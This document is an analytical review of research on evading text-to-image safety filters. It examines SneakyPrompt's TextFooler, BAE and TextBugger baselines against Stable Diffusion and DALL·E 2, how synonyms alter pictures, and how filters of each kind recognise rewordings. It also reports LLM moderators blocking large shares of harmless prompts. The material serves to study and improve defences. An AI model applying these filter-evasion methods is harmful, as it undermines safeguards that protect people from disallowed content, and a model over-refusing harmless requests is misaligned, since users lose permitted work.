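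The method takes a lot of computation even though it needs few rounds of queries. On the ChatGPT prompts, which averaged about ten words, the attack tested an average of 19 versions of each prompt, about ten of which had a word deleted to produce the ranking. Gao and colleagues typically used 15 pictures to score their results, and generating that many for every version would take roughly 290 pictures per prompt. Attacking 100 prompts with one measure and one type of misspelling took about three days on one GPU, or 43 minutes per prompt.

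This ranking solves the problem of tied scores only for fidelity tests. In "a grey cat and a brown dog on a sofa", deleting "cat" would remove an animal from most of the pictures, so the word would get a high score even though the toy filter's verdict stayed the same. But to disguise a prompt, an attacker needs a word that affects the verdict and that they can change without affecting the picture. The toy filter reacts only to "cat" and "dog", which are also the main subjects of the picture.

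## What the experiments on Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 measured

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) tested TextFooler and BAE against the safety filters of Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2, as baselines for a new attack built for image generators. TextFooler and BAE got nearly every prompt past Stable Diffusion's filter once, but fewer than a third of those prompts passed again with a new random seed. Neither attack got any prompt past DALL·E 2's filter. The new attack did at least as well as both baselines on every measure.

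The paper came out in May 2023, and a revised version followed in November for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The revision has the same baseline figures for Stable Diffusion's own filter, but it defines the rates differently and adds a test with a stricter filter.

### The test on Stable Diffusion

Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts for disallowed pictures and gave them to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its original filter. The filter turns the finished picture into a CLIP vector and compares it with the vectors of 17 disallowed concepts. If any cosine similarity is above a threshold, the filter blocks the picture and the user gets a black image.

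The filter never reads the prompt, so rewording can affect the verdict only by changing the picture.

The filter blocked only 63% of the original prompts, so 74 of the 200 passed without any rewording.

The comparison also included TextBugger, which alters characters as well as words. Yang and colleagues ran all three attacks in TextAttack with its default settings, so "BAE" here means TextAttack's version, which replaces words but never inserts new ones.

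| Attack | Bypass rate | Re-use rate | FID against original pictures | Queries per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99.20% | 29.01% | 149.42 | 27.56 |
| BAE | 93.57% | 26.85% | 158.78 | 43.31 |
| TextBugger | 100.00% | 38.65% | 165.94 | 41.45 |

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much two sets of pictures differ, and a lower value means they are more alike. The FID column gives the value for the pictures from the first successful pass.

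The two versions of the paper define the bypass rate differently. The May version divides the number of successful prompts by the total number of queries, which cannot produce these figures. TextFooler returns at most one successful prompt per search and used 27.56 queries on average, so its rate could be at most 1/27.56, or about 3.6%. The November version divides by the number of adversarial prompts, presumably the reworded prompts the attack returned. That definition fits the figures better, although 93.57% does not correspond to a whole number of prompts out of either 200 or the 126 that the filter blocked. The figure may be an average over several runs.

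The May definition also counted a pass only if the picture kept its disallowed content. The November definition drops this condition, but the figures are the same in both versions, so it is unclear whether anyone checked the pictures before counting a pass. A bypass rate of 99.20% may include many harmless pictures that the filter correctly let through.

### Why most successes did not repeat

With TextFooler, 71% of the prompts that had succeeded failed when the model generated a new image from the same prompt. Yang and colleagues explain that the attacks make small changes or use synonyms, and that such changes stop working with a different random seed.

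Selection alone could produce a gap like this. An attack tries many versions of a prompt and stops when one passes, so it tends to pick out versions that passed by luck. As an illustration, suppose that every try passes independently with probability 0.15, whatever the wording. The probability of at least one pass in 27 tries is

1 − 0.85²⁷ ≈ 0.988.

The attack would have a bypass rate of 98.8%, but the successful prompt would pass only 15% of the time if resubmitted. An attacker could have done equally well by submitting the original prompt 27 times without rewording it.

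The real attacks had fewer chances than this, because TextFooler and BAE use some of their queries to rank words by deleting them, and only a replacement can count as a success. But luck could still account for both of TextFooler's rates. If 14 of its roughly 27 queries were replacements and each passed with probability 0.29, the bypass rate would be 1 − 0.71¹⁴, or 99.2%, and the re-use rate would be 29%. This too is only an illustration, because the split between deletions and replacements is a guess and versions of one prompt probably don't pass independently.

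These calculations don't rule out that rewording had an effect. It may have raised the chance of a pass from 5% to 29%, for example. To find out, the researchers would have needed to resubmit the blocked prompts unchanged, with a new seed each time and as many tries as the attacks had. The table of baselines has no row for this test.

Other results in the paper support the idea that the seed matters. Prompts from the purpose-built attack that had passed a text-only filter passed it again every time, because the same words always get the same result. When the filter checked the image, between 28% and 41% of the prompts that had passed failed on re-use. The baselines' prompts failed on re-use far more often than that against Stable Diffusion's filter, so their initial successes probably depended more on chance.

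The re-use rates are also too uncertain to rank TextFooler against BAE. They differ by only two percentage points, and with about 120 successful prompts, each repeated once, the standard error would be around four points.

### What FID can tell about the pictures

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced FID to measure how closely a generator's pictures resemble real ones. A program runs every picture through Inception, an image-recognition network, which turns it into a vector of 2,048 numbers. It then summarises each set of pictures by the mean of its vectors and by their covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. If the two means are μ and ν and the covariance matrices are A and B, then

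FID = ‖μ − ν‖² + Tr(A) + Tr(B) − 2 Tr((A^½ B A^½)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each picture had only one number, with standard deviations σ and τ in the two sets, the formula would reduce to

FID = (μ − ν)² + (σ − τ)².

Two sets with the same mean and spread score 0, and the score has no upper limit.

FID compares whole sets of pictures without measuring whether each picture matches its prompt. Suppose the correct pictures for four prompts show a cat, a dog, a chair and a lamp. If a generator produces those same four pictures but gives every prompt the wrong one, its FID against the correct set is still 0.

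You also can't tell from a high FID how many pictures changed. In the one-number case, suppose the original pictures have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. If every picture's number rises by 2.83, the standard deviation stays the same and the FID is 2.83², or about 8. If a random 20% of the pictures rise by 10 and the rest don't change, the mean rises to 2 and the standard deviation to 5, so the FID is 2² + 2², which is also 8. The same FID could therefore come from a small change of style in every picture or from one picture in five showing something else entirely.

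Yang and colleagues give two reference values. For pictures that Stable Diffusion drew from the original prompts without a filter, the FID against a collection of more than 40,000 real disallowed pictures was 113.20. For pictures of cats and dogs, it was 299.06. Both values use the real pictures for comparison, so they don't provide a scale for the FID column in the first table, which uses generated pictures instead. The paper also reports each attack's FID against the real pictures, and these values can go on the same scale:

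| Set of pictures | FID against real pictures | Same prompts, new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, no filter | 113.20 | |
| TextFooler | 180.05 | 205.18 |
| BAE | 186.74 | 202.47 |
| TextBugger | 190.49 | 208.25 |
| Cats and dogs | 299.06 | |

On the first pass, the pictures generated from the attacked prompts were 36% to 42% of the way from the originals to the cats and dogs. With new seeds, they were about halfway. As groups, the pictures had clearly moved away from what the original prompts described. The paper's claim that these attacks often lose the intended content rests on these averages, which don't measure what share of the pictures lost their content.

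The small number of pictures makes the values even less reliable. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) reports that FID usually needs more than 50,000 pictures and that smaller samples can overstate it. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 pictures from the original prompts. A thousand vectors can vary in at most 999 independent directions, fewer than half of the 2,048 that the covariance matrix is supposed to describe.

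Using equally small samples for every attack would not solve this. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) proves that the error depends on the generator being tested, so one generator can get a better score than another only because its error is smaller. Even 50,000 samples may be too few. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an artificial example with 2,048 numbers per sample in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently put two sets in the wrong order. The nine-point gap between TextFooler and BAE in the first table is therefore weak evidence that TextFooler's pictures stayed closer to the originals.

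Yang and colleagues attribute the rise in FID on re-use to the random seeds, but sample size may also explain part of it. If they scored only the pictures that passed, the re-use sets would have been much smaller than the first ones, which alone could have raised the score.

*CADMA* (2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, adds that FID combines the quality and variety of the pictures in one number, so a reader cannot tell which of them changed. It contrasts FID with scores for single pictures, such as CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches a text. Comparing each new picture with its original prompt using such a score would suit this experiment better. Yang and colleagues used a score of this kind to analyse their own attack, but the baseline table has only FID.

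### What the attacks could see

TextFooler and BAE need a confidence score, and TextAttack runs both as attacks on classifiers. Stable Diffusion's filter only decides whether to block an image, so its output had to be converted into a form TextAttack could use. The paper does not make clear how this was done.

One option is to treat the verdict as a confidence of 1 or 0, but that would make the word ranking almost useless, as with the toy filter in the previous section. The query counts are also too low to average out much of the seed's effect.

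A second option is to use the filter's internal similarities. For a separate analysis, Yang and colleagues converted each filter's output to a scale from 0 to 1, with values above 0.5 meaning "block". If TextFooler and BAE received this score, their results would overstate what a user of an online service could do.

The paper's introduction suggests a third possibility, that re-use rates are low because the search for altered texts does not take the safety filter into account. That would make sense if the researchers had first used the attacks to fool another text classifier and then tried the results on the generator. But the paper defines its query counts as queries sent to the generator during the search, and it is unclear what those queries were for if the search did not use the filter's output.

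Stable Diffusion's filter was easy to bypass under any of these options. On the scale from 0 to 1, the original prompts averaged 0.546 for this filter, just above the blocking threshold, and between 0.791 and 1.000 for the four other filters in that analysis. The scales may not be strictly comparable, but the other filters also blocked more of the original prompts, between 75% and 100%. Yang and colleagues tried only their own attack on those four, so the baselines' bypass rates of 94% to 100% apply to the most permissive filter in the study.

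### A stricter filter and DALL·E 2

For the November version, Yang and colleagues combined Stable Diffusion's filter with a second one that blocks any prompt containing a non-English word. TextBugger's bypass rate fell from 100% to 36.38%, because many of its altered spellings are not English words. BAE's rate fell only slightly, to 90.38%. TextFooler, which takes whole words from a synonym list, stayed at 99.20%.

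The re-use rates are harder to interpret. TextFooler's rate was again 29.01%. A repeat with new seeds would be very unlikely to give the same result to two decimal places, so Yang and colleagues probably carried the earlier figure over. BAE's rate fell from 26.85% to 17.25%, even though a prompt containing only English words will pass the word filter every time. Chance may explain much of that drop, given the small number of prompts.

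DALL·E 2 was the only commercial service in the study, and its filter was a true black box. TextFooler and BAE both had a bypass rate of 0%, and TextBugger had 1%. If the researchers tried all 200 prompts, 1% is two prompts, and the 0% results are compatible with a true bypass rate of up to about 1.5%.

The difference from Stable Diffusion probably has several causes. The attacks had no score from DALL·E 2 to guide them, and its filter may have been more accurate. Chance also seems to have mattered less, since every prompt from the purpose-built attack that passed DALL·E 2's filter once passed again on re-use. The same was true of text-only filters, which suggests that DALL·E 2's filter relied mainly on the prompt. An attack on such a filter can't succeed just because a generated image happens to pass.

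Both generators date from 2022, and current services check requests in more ways than either did. There seems to be no replication of the TextFooler and BAE results from 2025 or 2026. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* describes a newer test of five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 under several filters, which also covers unaltered prompts. Its "risk ratio" reflects how often risky content gets past the filter. For unaltered prompts, the ratio averaged 2% with a keyword list, 19% with the text classifier NSFW-T, 47% with the image filter Q16 and 67% with another image filter, NSFW-I. For NSFW-I, it ranged from 6% to 94% depending on the type of content. An attack's success rate against a filter like NSFW-I means little unless the rate for unaltered prompts is subtracted.

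## Why a substituted word changes the picture

FID can show that a set of pictures has moved away from the original prompts, but not which words caused the change. Much of the change probably occurs because an image generator has to draw the nouns in its prompt. A sentiment classifier only labels a whole review "positive" or "negative", so one wrong noun often does no harm. Changing "a delightful film about a dog" to "a delightful film about a lamp" leaves the review positive, but makes an image generator draw a lamp instead of a dog.

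Gao and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion with misspellings instead of synonyms. Their reason is that a synonym attack may pick a less common word with several meanings, and the generator is then likely to draw the wrong meaning.

### What BERT-Attack and PWWS did to three prompts

Gao and colleagues ran two word-level attacks on simple prompts. BERT-Attack takes its replacement words from a masked language model, and PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) takes them from WordNet.

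In its original form, PWWS attacks a classifier. For each word i, it finds the synonym that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the original label. Let ΔPᵢ be that reduction, and let Sᵢ be the reduction when a placeholder replaces the word. PWWS gives the word a score of

Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ

and substitutes words in order of their scores until the label changes. A word therefore ranks high only if it matters to the classifier and also has an effective replacement, whereas TextFooler ranks the words before it looks for replacements. PWWS has no sentence-similarity check and relies on WordNet to supply words with the same meaning.

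For these runs, Gao and colleagues replaced the classifier's confidence with their t-test measure, which compares how well the old and new pictures match the original prompt. The attacks made these changes:

| Original wording | BERT-Attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| a red ball on green grass | a red field on green grass | a red orchis on green grass |
| a white cat sleeping | a green cat sleeping | a white guy sleeping |
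| a wooden chair sitting in the sand | a wooden camera sitting in the sand | a wooden chairwoman sitting in the baroness |

BERT-Attack's replacement words fit the sentence but differ in meaning from the originals. "Camera" can replace "chair" because either object can lie in the sand, and "green" can replace "white" because both are colours. BERT-Attack includes the original word in BERT's input, but that did not keep the replacements close to it in meaning.

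The words from PWWS are synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word. A "chair" can be the person who leads a meeting, "cat" is old slang for a man, and WordNet lists "orchis" with "ball" as an anatomical term. "Baroness" probably comes from the entry for the novelist George Sand, which includes her title, Baroness Dudevant. Chiang and Lee counted PWWS's replacements and found that such errors are typical.

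"Orchis" is also a rare word. It is the name of a genus of orchids too, so a generator that has learned the word at all would probably draw a flower.

These runs were meant to change the picture, so each search favoured words that made the pictures match the prompt less closely. If the candidates for "ball" included "sphere", the search would have been unlikely to choose it. The examples therefore can't be used to estimate how often an attempt to disguise a prompt would fail, but they show that the attacks' rules for preserving meaning allow "chair" to be replaced with "camera".

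An attack on a filter would choose words differently but could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a filter blocks prompts about cats, and the candidates for "cat" are "feline" and "guy". If only "guy" passes the filter, TextFooler will choose it and the attack will count as a success, although the picture will no longer show a cat.

### The same errors in TextFooler

The TextFooler paper describes similar errors in its own results. One is confusion between word senses, the same kind of error as "chairwoman". For example, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Show" can mean "give evidence of", but not in this sentence.

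Another problem is bad grammar. "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". The error may matter less to a generator than to a human reader, because a generator can often draw a recognisable scene from a list of nouns. But this substitution also changes the vehicle, so the man would probably appear with a motorcycle instead of a bicycle.

The paper also describes changes in content that matter for one task but not another, such as "kid" becoming "girl" in the earlier example. In an image prompt, almost every noun, colour and number matters.

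### Losing the subject without changing its name

A picture can lose its subject even when the word for it stays in the prompt. In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) designed an attack that changes or adds other words until the subject disappears or blends into something else. They tested it on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a dataset of labelled photographs. Each category had a short prompt, such as "A photo of a bat", and a longer description written by GPT-4.

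The attack has white-box access to Stable Diffusion. For each position in the prompt, it keeps a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary and feeds the generator a correspondingly weighted mixture of word vectors. CLIP then classifies the picture. Because the mixture can change smoothly, the attack can compute gradients and adjust the probabilities to minimise

loss = max(0, score of the correct category − highest other score + κ).

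With κ set to 30, the loss reaches zero only when some wrong category scores at least 30 higher than the correct one. A mask prevents the attack from replacing the subject's noun. Two more loss terms favour fluent text and a high BERTScore similarity to the original prompt. After 100 rounds of adjustment, the attack samples up to 100 altered prompts from the final probabilities.

Du and colleagues counted an attack as successful if CLIP no longer recognised the correct category. They compared their method with random changes:

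| Prompts | Success, random changes | Success, gradient attack | Text similarity, random changes | Text similarity, gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 79.2% | 91.1% | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Long | 41.4% | 81.2% | 0.94 | 0.84 |

On short prompts, the gradient attack succeeded only 12 percentage points more often than random changes, so these prompts were easy to break without a careful search. Long prompts held up better against random changes, perhaps because the extra words keep describing the subject. But the random changes also altered a smaller part of the text, as the similarity of 0.94 suggests.

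The success rates may be too high, because they include the classifier's ordinary mistakes and there is no failure rate for unaltered prompts to compare them with. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows how high that failure rate can be for some categories. When Stable Diffusion drew cassette players, another classifier ranked "cassette player" first for only 5.4% of the pictures, but in the top five for 96.6%. ImageNet has many other near-duplicate categories, including dozens of dog breeds.

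The BERTScore similarity term did little to preserve the meaning. On long prompts, the attack without either text constraint succeeded 91.3% of the time, with an average text similarity of 0.37. Adding only the BERTScore term raised the similarity to 0.51, while adding only the fluency term raised it to 0.79. With both terms, the similarity reached 0.84, but the attack still removed or changed the subject in most cases, at least as measured by CLIP.

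Du and colleagues suggest several reasons why a subject disappears. One is that some subjects take shape earlier in denoising than others. They measured this by comparing the unfinished picture at each step with the final one. They propose that the faster subject fixes the outline and leaves no room for the slower one. In a long description of a mountain, replacing "peak" with "peafowl" produced a picture of the bird with no mountain.

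Subjects with similar outlines can also merge. "A photo of a silver salmon and a feather" produced a feather in the shape of a salmon. To test this explanation, Du and colleagues had the model draw a salmon for the first eight steps and then switched the prompt to a feather. The result closely resembled the merged picture. When they switched to a magician instead, no magician appeared.

These results suggest that disguising a prompt is hard, because the picture has to stay the same even though the change often replaces the subject's own name. But they don't measure how often paraphrases fail. The gradient attack searched for words that would break the picture, and many of its changes introduced new objects. A carefully chosen synonym should do less damage than a random noun.

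### Words with several meanings

Sometimes an added word changes which meaning the generator draws. In tests by Du and colleagues, "A photo of a bat" usually produced the animal, while "A photo of a bat and a ball" produced baseball equipment. The model's attention map linked "bat" to the wooden stick, so the generator had used the word, but in a different sense. Adding "and a traitor" to a prompt for a warthog also produced something like a military vehicle or aircraft, presumably because "Warthog" is the nickname of an American attack aircraft.

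White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, propose an explanation based on the text encoder. They found that CLIP represents a word with several meanings roughly as a sum of those meanings:

vector("bat") ≈ a × animal + b × club.

"Schrödinger's Bat" shows that Stable Diffusion can draw two unrelated things in one picture when it is given the sum of the encodings of their words. It also shows that editing the encoding of an ambiguous word can influence which meaning appears. The paper suggests that such an encoding contains the word's different meanings at once. If so, replacing "club" with "bat" in a prompt adds an animal component that the original prompt did not have.

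Image generators don't often draw two meanings of an ambiguous word in the same picture. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 generators on 171 ambiguous English words, using each word alone as the prompt, with 50 seeds per word. People saw more than one meaning in about 5% of the pictures. Some words also produced famous characters. For example, "bat" often produced Batman.

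More often, the generator settles on one meaning, which *Follow the Flow* (2025) notes is often the most common one. This is a particular problem for synonym attacks, because "crane" may be a good replacement for "hoist" but the generator may draw the bird. *Follow the Flow* also describes a repair in which the user specifies the intended meaning and a program swaps in a clean vector for it. This gave the right meaning in 95% of cases, which suggests that the choice depends largely on the ambiguous word's vector.

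More context also helps the generator draw the intended meaning. Kaskov and colleagues translated short Russian prompts into English words with several meanings. For example, the Russian for a romantic meeting becomes "date", which can produce a picture of the fruit. The generator drew an unintended meaning 50% of the time, but the rate fell to 22% when a language model expanded the Russian prompt into a fuller description before translation. This drop is more informative than the starting rate, which follows almost automatically from the test. If two Russian words both become "date", every picture of one meaning is wrong for the user who wanted the other, so the errors average about 50% whichever meaning the generator prefers.

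### Exact synonyms can fail too

All the substitutions so far changed the meaning in some way. A better test of the generator uses words that people agree mean the same. *DialectGen* (Zhou, An and colleagues, 2025) builds such a test by replacing one standard American English word in each prompt with a regional dialect word, such as "kicks" for "sneakers" or the Singaporean "sotong" for "squid". Two speakers of the dialect had to agree that each pair of prompts meant exactly the same and that the dialect version was not ambiguous.

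The researchers then scored how well the pictures from both versions matched the standard wording:

drop = (score for standard prompt − score for dialect prompt) / score for standard prompt.

The dialect word lowered human ratings for Stable Diffusion 1.4 by 28% on prompts of up to about six words. The drop was 14% on prompts of about nine words or more, probably because the extra words gave more clues to the meaning. These are average scores, so the 28% drop could mean that most pictures were slightly worse or that a minority showed something else entirely.

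Unfamiliar words caused much larger drops in an automatic score. In short prompts, the score fell by 4% to 11% for British words and by 23% to 47% for Indian English words, depending on the image generator. British spellings and words are common in training data, while words like "brinjal" (eggplant) are much rarer. Zhou, An and colleagues also found that the size of the drop was correlated with a word's frequency in the training data.

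Changing only the text encoder repaired most of the damage in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training the encoder to give a dialect prompt nearly the same vector as its standard version raised the average score on dialect prompts from 57.8 to 77.7, almost the same as the original model's 77.9 on standard prompts. The rest of the generator could evidently already draw what the dialect prompts described but had been receiving the wrong vectors.

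A text-based attack could therefore replace a word with a perfect synonym that any human checker would accept and still produce the wrong picture. Better similarity checks would not solve this problem, which is separate from the low rate of valid substitutions in text classification.

### Substitutions that keep the picture

Some substitutions do work. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* collected synonyms to test whether removing an object from a generator also removes it under other names. The researchers used ChatGPT, thesauruses and image searches to find the synonyms, then had a classifier check Stable Diffusion's pictures against the original category:

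| Original | Replacement | Original category ranked first | Original category in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| church | (unchanged) | 84.4% | 100% |
| church | chapel | 80.0% | 100% |
| garbage truck | (unchanged) | 83.2% | 99.2% |
| garbage truck | refuse truck | 80.0% | 100% |
| gas pump | (unchanged) | 69.0% | 97.0% |
| gas pump | petrol pump | 85.0% | 100% |
| gas pump | fuel pump | 47.5% | 65.0% |
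| French horn | (unchanged) | 99.6% | 100% |
| French horn | double horn | 37.5% | 65.0% |

"Refuse truck" and "petrol pump" worked about as well as the original names. "Double horn" correctly names a common type of French horn, but it produced much less reliable pictures. This fits the dialect results, since the successful replacements are familiar phrases with one obvious visual meaning.

The list makes synonyms look safer than they are. The researchers kept a synonym only if the classifier ranked the original category in its top five for more than half of the synonym's pictures, and they found no good synonym for "golf ball". The classifier also recognised every picture of a "paraglider" as a parachute, although the two look different, so a picture can keep its category while losing details that the original prompt described.

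Changing the wording around the main nouns may alter the picture less. Kim and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures for harmless prompts in standard English and in several dialects, using the same seed for each pair. The paired pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.91, higher than that of pictures from different standard prompts in the same category. Similarity was lower for prompts with toxic content. They suspect that the generator handled unfamiliar words badly, but they could not rule out a change in meaning.

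The results of Kim's test look better than those of Zhou, An and colleagues, who deliberately changed the central word in each scene description. If the dialect versions kept most of the central nouns, that would explain much of the difference.

Replacing an adjective with a synonym may also change the picture fairly little. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing words for colour, size or texture with synonyms changed a prompt's vector very little. The test used models that match images with text and generated no pictures, so it shows only that the generator's input might stay similar.

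Famous titles are a special case because most prompts aren't tied to a well-known image. Many generators respond to "The Dark Side of the Moon" with the prism from the Pink Floyd album cover, even if the prompt doesn't mention the band. In *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) tested five generators on 767 well-known works and found that they often reproduced the familiar image even after synonyms replaced words in the title. The generators seem to recognise the phrase as a whole, so changing a word matters less.

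### Newer generators

Generators have changed a great deal since the early attack experiments, and many now use much larger text encoders. One might expect these to understand synonyms better, but the dialect test gives mixed results. The table shows the drop in human ratings when one dialect word replaced its standard equivalent:

| Generator | Short prompts | Longer prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 28.2% | 14.3% |
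| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 36.4% | 23.3% |
| DALL·E 2 | 38.6% | 17.7% |
| DALL·E 3 | 26.6% | 12.2% |
| DALL·E 3 with prompt rewriting | 20.2% | 6.6% |
| gpt-image-1 | 22.2% | 9.0% |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 both add the language model T5 to CLIP, yet their scores dropped more than Stable Diffusion 1.4's. This does not necessarily mean they handled fewer dialect words correctly, because each drop is relative to the generator's own score on standard prompts. A generator that draws those prompts better has a higher score, which can fall further when a prompt contains an unknown word. Still, the larger encoders clearly did not prevent the drops.

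Other tests gave similar results. Kaskov and colleagues found no correlation between the size of a generator's text encoder and how often it drew two meanings of a word at once. In 2026, Spingarn and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 but left out a benchmark's sections on rare and misspelled words, because the generators often failed on them even with normal text vectors. FLUX.2 was unreliable on rare words even though its encoder is Qwen3, a modern language model.

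Spingarn and colleagues found that newer generators need little beyond a prompt's individual words and their positions, but this does not hold for older generators. When the researchers erased the context from the token vectors of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion XL, which have an older type of denoiser, the pictures were at least as good as the normal ones in only 0.2% and 4% of comparisons, respectively. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also has this older type of denoiser, so a substituted word in its prompt may affect the picture through the vectors of other words as well as its own.

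Rewriting the prompt seems to help more than using a larger encoder. DALL·E 3 can have a language model expand the prompt before drawing, and this reduced the drop on longer dialect prompts from 12.2% to 6.6%. OpenAI's gpt-image-1, from 2025, also did better than the open models. Newer services may handle unusual words better, but these tests did not include them.

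## Why filters often still recognise a reworded prompt

A substitute word that preserves the picture must also get past the filter, and whether it does depends on what the filter checks. A keyword list misses any synonym that isn't on it. Some filters check only the finished picture, not the wording. Others judge the meaning of the prompt, and these vary widely in how well they recognise synonyms.

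### A test with synonyms

*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) tested several text filters on synonyms. A language model wrote prompts about a list of harmful concepts, then replaced each concept with a synonym. It also wrote a harmless version of each prompt by removing the concept. If the blocked concept were "cat", the three versions might be "a cat asleep on a sofa", "a feline asleep on a sofa" and "a dog asleep on a sofa".

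The table shows the share of prompts that each filter classified correctly. Half of the prompts in each column were harmless, so guessing would score 50%.

| Filter | Concept named | Synonym used |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 80.5% | 54.9% |
| Distance between CLIP vectors | 62.8% | 55.7% |
| Distance measured by BERTScore | 63.2% | 54.9% |
| Language model (7 billion parameters) | 74.7% | 76.4% |
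| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% |

Latent Guard is the researchers' own filter, which they trained only on prompts that named the concept. The figures measure whether a filter recognises the synonym, not whether a generator would still draw the same thing.

### Keyword lists

The keyword list in this test blocks a prompt if a forbidden term appears anywhere in it, even inside a longer word. A list containing "cat" would block "a cathedral at dawn" but pass "a feline asleep on a sofa". On prompts reworded with synonyms, the list did little better than guessing, and it probably did that well only because some of the synonyms were also on the list.

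Keyword lists vary widely in quality. *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) tested a ready-made list on 10,000 harmless prompts from DiffusionDB and 5,750 harmful prompts, 2,000 of which came from an attack. The list caught 15.6% of the harmful prompts. The list in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* caught 92.9% of the harmful prompts in its own benchmark, but it was built from the most frequent keywords that GPT-4o extracted from those same prompts. It would probably do worse on prompts written by other people.

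### Text classifiers

A text classifier learns from labelled examples which wordings go with harmful content. A common synonym may have appeared in those examples with the same label, in which case swapping it in changes little. With a rare synonym, the classifier relies more on the rest of the prompt. TextFooler and BAE search for synonyms the classifier hasn't learned to link with harmful content, and they often find them when it returns confidence scores.

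A classifier can also block unfamiliar wording, as NSFW-T did with the harmless prompt in African American Vernacular English. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, what seems to be the same classifier caught 83.5% of the harmful prompts but blocked 14.6% of the harmless ones. Another classifier, based on DistilBERT, caught 63.5% of the harmful prompts and blocked only 2.2% of the harmless ones.

### Distance to a blocked concept

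Some filters turn the prompt and each blocked concept into vectors, and block the prompt if its vector is too close to any concept's vector. Such a filter should recognise synonyms, since encoders place words with similar meanings near each other. But plain CLIP vectors gave poor results in the test by Liu and colleagues, even when the prompt named the concept.

The other words in the prompt are a large part of the problem. Take the simplified encoder from earlier, which averages word vectors that all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A prompt of n words that includes the blocked word has a cosine similarity of

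1 / √n

to that word. For ten words this is 0.32, and for 25 words it is 0.20. If a synonym with a cosine of 0.9 replaces the blocked word, the ten-word figure falls only to 0.28. The synonym does stay close to the original, but both versions are far from the concept. Real word vectors are not at right angles, so a harmless prompt could also reach 0.3, and a threshold low enough to catch the synonym would block many harmless prompts.

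Latent Guard reduces this dilution with cross-attention, the mechanism that image generators use to read prompts. The tokens of the blocked concept supply the queries, and the tokens of the prompt supply the keys and values. The tokens most relevant to the concept therefore get the most weight. When the filter checks "a feline asleep on a sofa" for the concept "cat", most of the weight should go to "feline". The result is a prompt vector h_p for that particular concept, and the filter blocks the prompt if

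cos(h_c, h_p) > threshold

for any blocked concept, where h_c is the vector of the concept.

Training moves h_p towards h_c when the prompt contains the concept and away from it when the prompt doesn't. Each harmless twin differs from its harmful prompt in little more than the concept, so the filter has to learn which words matter. Liu and colleagues measured the twins' effect with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Without the twins, the AUC for prompts that named the concept fell from 0.985 to 0.922. For synonyms it fell from 0.914 to 0.607, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give.

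The filter also worked on concepts that were not in its training data, correctly classifying 82.4% of prompts that used synonyms. Developers can therefore block a new concept by adding it to the list, without retraining the filter. But the list still has to cover the concept in some form. When Liu and colleagues removed half the concepts from the list, accuracy on a separate collection of prompts fell from 79.4% to 60.0%.

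### Language models as moderators

A language model can read the whole request and judge what it asks for, without a list of concepts. In the synonym test, replacing the concept made no real difference to the language model's accuracy. However, language models can also block many harmless requests, as Jin, Weng and colleagues found:

| Prompt checker | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
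|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 76.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 86.7% | 28.7% |

"With examples" means that the model's instructions included a few sample prompts. GPT-4o caught the most harmful prompts but blocked more than half of the harmless ones, which would make an image service nearly unusable. OpenAI's moderation service blocked fewer harmless prompts but missed more harmful ones. The choice of categories probably explains part of its low score. It caught only 5% of the prompts that infringed copyright, which a general moderation service may not check for.

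The models in this table date from 2024. Current ones are far more capable, so the exact figures are out of date. But a developer still has to choose between catching more harmful prompts and blocking fewer harmless ones.

### Picture checkers

If "a feline" and "a cat" produce the same picture, a filter that checks only the picture will give both prompts the same result. A synonym can therefore help a prompt get past the filter only by changing the picture. Whether the prompt gets through depends on how well the filter recognises the picture's content.

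*JailbreakDiffBench* tested image filters on 11,439 pictures from ten generators, labelled by human annotators. Q16 caught 41.0% of the harmful pictures and blocked 6.4% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o caught 86.4% and blocked only 2.9%, a far lower rate of false alarms than when it judged prompts. One possible reason is that a prompt doesn't fully determine what the picture will show. The comparison is rough, though, because the pictures and prompts came from different sets.

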